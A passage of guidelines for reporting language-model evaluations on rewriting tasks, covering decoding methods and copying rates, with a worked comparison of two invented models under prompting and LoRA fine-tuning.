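- **Decoding.** The report should name the decoding method, which can affect how often a model copies.
- **Copying rate.** For rewriting tasks, the report should give the identical ratio and a measure of partial copying, because some scores reward unchanged text. It should also estimate how many inputs needed no change.

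For the two invented models, a report might state that A scored 60 and B scored 70 with the best of ten prompts, chosen separately for each model on 200 validation sentences. After LoRA training on the same 5,000 pairs, A averaged 80 and B averaged 75 over three runs each. When prompted, A returned 30% of the sentences unchanged and B returned 4%, but after training both returned about 2%. These results would make B the better choice for prompting and A the better choice for fine-tuning, and copying may account for much of A's low prompted score.
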